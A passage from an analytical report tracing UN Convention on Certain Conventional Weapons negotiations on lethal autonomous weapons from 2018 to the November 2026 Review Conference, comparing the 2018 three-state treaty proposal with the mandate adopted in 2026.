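States also disagreed about human rights law. Austria and Costa Rica wanted the conclusions to refer to ethics and human rights, while the United States and Russia argued that human rights law did not necessarily apply to autonomous weapons. The adopted text names the UN Charter, IHL and "relevant ethical perspectives" as guides for the Group's work, but not human rights law.

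### What the report kept

The three-state proposal takes up one sentence in the conclusions of the United Nations report, in a list of options that delegations had presented. The sentence omits the sponsors' names and the word "meaningful", which the United States had resisted. The list also includes the political declaration, followed by practical measures such as sharing experience of weapons reviews, and the view that no further legal measures were needed. The Group endorsed none of these options.

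The Group did adopt ten "possible guiding principles". Several restate existing obligations: international humanitarian law applies fully to all weapons, states must ensure accountability through a responsible chain of human command, and they must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful, as far as international law already obliges them to. Others recommend that developers assess and reduce risks, and that states consider safeguards against hacking and against terrorists acquiring the weapons.

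The remaining principles reflect more political bargaining. Under them, states should consider how the technology could help to uphold IHL, which preserved part of the American argument without the word "benefits". States should also avoid describing the machines as if they were human, and policy measures should not hamper peaceful uses of autonomous technology. Another principle is that the CCW "offers an appropriate framework" because it seeks a balance between military necessity and humanitarian considerations. By accepting that sentence, supporters of a treaty gave their opponents an argument against moving the issue to another forum, though it did not bar any state from doing so.

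The principle closest to the three-state proposal is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, since accountability cannot be transferred to a machine. Responsibility is a weaker requirement than control. An officer who fires the Swedish shell can answer for the attack in court without having seen, chosen or approved the vehicle it hits. A treaty on meaningful human control might have forbidden some such attacks, but the principle only requires that someone be accountable for them. The Group adopted all ten principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions", so they did not bind states or rule out a treaty.

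### The meeting of 21 to 23 November

The High Contracting Parties could still have chosen a different mandate when they met in November, chaired by Ambassador Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia. Gill presented the Group's report on the first day. On 22 November Human Rights Watch (2018) counted more than 80 national statements in favour of continuing the talks and none against, and urged the parties not to "simply roll over the current mandate". The parties nevertheless rolled it over. The same five states indicated that they could not support treaty negotiations in the CCW or anywhere else, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Fragile diplomatic talks on killer robots limp forward* (2018).

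The main dispute was over how many days of talks to hold in 2019. Some states wanted twenty, to speed up the work, and the Group had recommended ten. Russia alone insisted on fewer than ten, and the parties settled on seven. The meeting ended at 11:55 p.m. on Friday 23 November. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2018 Meeting of CCW High Contracting Parties* lists fourteen Russian interventions in the debate on the final report, more than for any other state. Some of them probably concerned incendiary weapons, which Russia had removed as a separate item from the next year's agenda.

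It is unclear why Russia wanted fewer days. Boulanin and colleagues and the Campaign both report the cut but give no Russian explanation. One possible reason is cost, since the CCW was short of money and had cancelled meetings in 2017 as a result. Some states in November stressed the expense of sending delegations, though Boulanin and colleagues do not say Russia was one of them. A shorter session also suited Russia because it thought negotiations were premature. In August a delegation that Gill did not name had asked for only five days. If that was Russia, seven may have been its compromise.

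In *Russia Blocks Move on Killer Robots Ban*, Klare attributes the failure to start negotiations mainly to Russia and quotes Stephen Goose of the Campaign, who said Russia had shown that the CCW was unlikely to make meaningful progress. Russia's opposition explains the loss of three meeting days better than it explains the failure to get a treaty mandate, because the United States and others had also refused the mandate and the Group had left it out of its recommendation almost three months earlier.

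The parties scheduled the seven days for 25 to 29 March and 20 to 21 August 2019, and appointed Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski of what is now North Macedonia to chair them.

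## Attempts to start treaty negotiations, 2019 to November 2026

The seven days of talks in 2019 produced an eleventh guiding principle but no instruction to negotiate a treaty. Under the new principle, interaction between humans and machines should ensure that any use of autonomous weapons complies with international law. This interaction may occur at various stages of a weapon's life, so a government could argue that careful design and testing were enough, without control at the moment of attack. In November 2019 the parties endorsed all eleven principles and gave the Group two more years to clarify and develop the "normative and operational framework" for the weapons. Supporters of a treaty could read that phrase as an invitation to prepare one, while opponents could read it as a reference to existing law.

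### The mandates of 2021 and 2023

The sixth Review Conference met from 13 to 17 December 2021. Many states wanted it to open treaty negotiations, but others, including the United States, Russia and India, were unwilling. Under the resulting compromise, the Group of Governmental Experts was to consider proposals and elaborate possible measures, and could use the CCW's existing protocols as an example (Group of Governmental Experts, 2022).

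The parties went further at their meeting of 15 to 17 November 2023, when they told the Group to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature" (CCW Meeting of the High Contracting Parties, *Final report*, 2025). An instrument could be a treaty, a declaration or a set of guidelines, much like the "Outcome Document" that Germany had suggested in August 2018. The Group now had until the Review Conference of 2026 to produce a text.

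### What Austria, Brazil and Chile did next

Brazil held a seminar on autonomous weapons at its naval war college in Rio de Janeiro in February 2020. In 2021 all three sponsors signed a joint paper on the framework with Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand. Brazil and Chile also wrote a paper with Mexico on elements that could lead to a legally binding instrument.

In September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 states, told the Group that they were ready to negotiate from the "rolling text", a draft that the Group's Dutch chair had been revising since 2024. By September 2026 more than 70 states supported that position, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The 42 states had called for negotiations on "an instrument", so a government could join them without committing to a treaty.

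Austria took the issue to the UN General Assembly, where no single state can block a resolution. It delivered a joint statement there for 70 states in 2022 and introduced the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023. In April 2024 it hosted a conference in Vienna, which 144 states attended. In its closing summary, Austria called for urgent work on a binding instrument. But unlike the states that met in Oslo in 2007 to discuss cluster munitions, the participants did not commit to concluding a treaty by a fixed date.

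Chile worked mainly through joint texts. Austria and Brazil were among the seven states that proposed a negotiating mandate in 2026, but Chile was not. Dozens of other supporters did not sponsor that proposal either, so Chile's absence does not show that it had changed its position.

### The General Assembly votes

In 2023, the General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, for a resolution asking the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. A year later, the committee voted 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, for informal consultations in New York. In 2025, 156 states supported a resolution urging the CCW's parties to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

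On 29 October 2026 the committee called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument", according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, publishes Løvold's reporting. The committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and China abstained, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the UN documents.

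Support held steady as the requests grew stronger, although the United States, which had voted for the 2023 text, later withdrew its support. The wording helped. Governments that wanted only voluntary guidelines could also vote for "an instrument", so the 163 votes overstate the support for a treaty.

None of these votes could start negotiations in the CCW. The Assembly can make recommendations to the CCW's parties, but the parties set the Group's mandate themselves, by consensus. Four of the five states outvoted in October belong to the CCW (North Korea does not), and any of the four could block the same request in Geneva. The Assembly could have convened its own treaty conference, as it did for the 2017 nuclear weapons ban, but the October resolution left the matter with the CCW.

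### From "meaningful" to "context-appropriate" control

In 2025 the Group's chair circulated a background paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and the critical functions of selecting and attacking targets, which had also concerned the sponsors. The paper appears in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. Its phrase omitted the sponsors' word "meaningful" and combined their noun, "control", with "judgment", the noun the United States preferred.

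The change from "meaningful" to "context-appropriate" matters more, because "meaningful" implies a minimum that applies everywhere, while "context-appropriate" lets the requirement vary with the situation. That is sensible for a weapon such as a ship's defensive gun. But a government could also claim that hardly any control is appropriate in a fast engagement, and the phrase alone does not rule out that claim.

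The Group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, its chair told a preparatory meeting (UN transcript, 2026). According to 日本時事新聞, the report describes LAWS as weapons that can identify, select and attack targets without operator intervention. This description excludes cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack chooses the specific target and the timing. Under the report, states should use the weapons under a responsible human command, restrict the types of target, the duration and the area, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

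The Swedish anti-tank shell fits the description, because the gunner chooses when to fire but not which vehicle to hit. These elements would probably still allow its use, since its search is already narrow and they require a way to recall it only "where feasible". They would mainly constrain weapons that search a wide area or for a long time, but they set no numerical limit on either.

The ICRC complained in a working paper that the Group had reaffirmed general principles of IHL without agreeing on the content of any prohibition or restriction. The ICRC wanted a protocol to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose behaviour users cannot predict. The second ban had wide support, according to the ICRC, but was left out of the final text.

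### The claim that negotiation was premature

The September report gave the Group an agreed description of the weapons. In 2018, opponents had cited the lack of one as a reason not to negotiate. Several of them still refused in 2026, which suggests that they had other objections all along.

Battlefield evidence also weakens the 2018 claim that there was nothing yet to regulate, though it is less clear than campaigners sometimes imply. UN investigators reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone programmed to strike without a data link to its operator, but they did not establish that it had killed anyone. Activists say that armed drones able to strike independently have appeared in a few conflict zones but are not widely used, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks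 Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) refers to lethal autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, whereas NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) describes the drones in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza as semi-autonomous and still controlled remotely by people. Part of the disagreement is probably about terms, because a drone can steer itself to a target after jamming cuts its link, even though a pilot selected that target. NPR also cites a UN finding that drones caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, but that figure covers all drones and does not show how many, if any, chose their own targets.

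### Rival proposals for the 2026 Review Conference

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that an open-ended expert group negotiate a new protocol in 2027. The group would meet for twenty-five days over three sessions and submit a draft to that year's annual meeting, as Løvold (2026) reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. Their proposal was more specific about timing and legal form than the 2018 proposal.

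It was less specific about content. The seven states named no particular prohibition or restriction and asked only that negotiators build on the Group's conclusions and elements. They argued that negotiators should settle the remaining disagreements during the talks, as Austria had told opponents in 2018.

Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was due to chair the committee responsible for the mandate, circulated a slower version on 23 October. Løvold reports that it provided for fifteen days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028 and a draft protocol by the end of 2028. Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year deadline and urged states to reject any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol or left the outcome unspecified.

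The United States proposed a non-binding document in a working paper of 4 November. It argued that states could revise such a document as technology and military practice changed, and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also repeated its view that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians, and said that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Under its plan, the Group would meet for ten days a year, finish a first version by the end of 2029 and report to the next Review Conference in 2031.

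The case for flexibility is strongest for technical guidance, such as how to test a system that keeps learning. It is weaker for a basic rule that a person must control an attack, because advances in technology should not make that rule obsolete. States could also have combined a short protocol with separately updated guidelines.

### The conference of 16 to 21 November 2026

Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced the parties to cancel some formal meetings. The parties never adopted the agenda or the rules. They also dropped the preamble of their final declaration and could not formally review how the Convention was working.

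Support for a treaty was much broader than in 2018. Stop Killer Robots reported 98 supporting states at the midpoint of the conference (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), and Reuters put the number at around 100. If at least 65 of those states were parties and willing to sign a request, they could have called a conference under Article 8, though its outcome would probably also have needed consensus.

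Most of the bargaining took place in private. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account, based partly on what delegates told each other in the corridors. By Thursday evening the draft included "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the negotiators tried a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates understood. Later that night they considered an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then removed the presumption.

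At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft mandate still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept any negotiations. By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference was gone. The conference adopted the mandate soon afterwards.

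Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. This is more true of Russia than of the United States, which had asked for an explicitly non-binding document and a five-year process and got neither. The word "negotiate" was dropped because Russia objected. The majority had already given up the guarantee of a binding protocol in the hope of winning over both governments.

### The 2026 mandate and the 2018 proposal

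The Group must now draft an instrument that specifies which principles and requirements of international humanitarian law apply to lethal autonomous weapons systems and how states should implement them. It must also consider whether states need to codify and develop the law. In its report, the Group will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

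| | 2018 proposal | 2026 mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Negotiate | Elaborate by consensus |
| Legal force | Binding | Undecided |
| Purpose | Ensure meaningful human control over critical functions | Specify how IHL applies and how to implement it |
| New law | Yes | The Group considers whether states need it |
| Deadline | None | Report to the parties' 2028 meeting |
| Meeting time | Not specified | Ten days a year |

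The word "elaborate" is a smaller concession than the argument over it suggests. In 2009 the General Assembly convened the Arms Trade Treaty conference "to elaborate a legally binding instrument", and the work ended in a treaty. The important difference from the 2018 proposal is that the Group's mandate omits the words "legally binding". The Group must now draft a text, which it did not have to do in 2018, but the text need not be a treaty.

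The change of purpose could matter as much. If the instrument only explains existing IHL, it will include human control only to the extent that governments agree IHL already requires it, and they have disagreed about that since the talks began. The drafters can draw on the September elements for some material on control, but the mandate does not oblige them to turn it into a rule.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, welcomed a mandate "to begin drafting an instrument" as a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument. Both descriptions are accurate, because the Group has moved from collecting elements to drafting a text, but the parties have put off the decision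 that Austria, Brazil and Chile asked them to make in 2018.

The Group will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and its chair will brief the parties at their annual meeting on 10 to 12 November. In 2028, as in 2018, a proposal for a binding protocol will need consensus first in the Group and then among the parties. Even if the parties adopted a protocol in November 2028, it could not take effect before mid-2029, because a protocol takes effect six months after the twentieth state accepts it.

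Løvold argues that states serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW, and Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials want governments to consider doing so. 日本時事新聞 objects that a treaty without the United States, Russia and China would bind Japan but none of the military powers around it. Supporters of a treaty outside the CCW would have to show that it could influence governments that had not joined.
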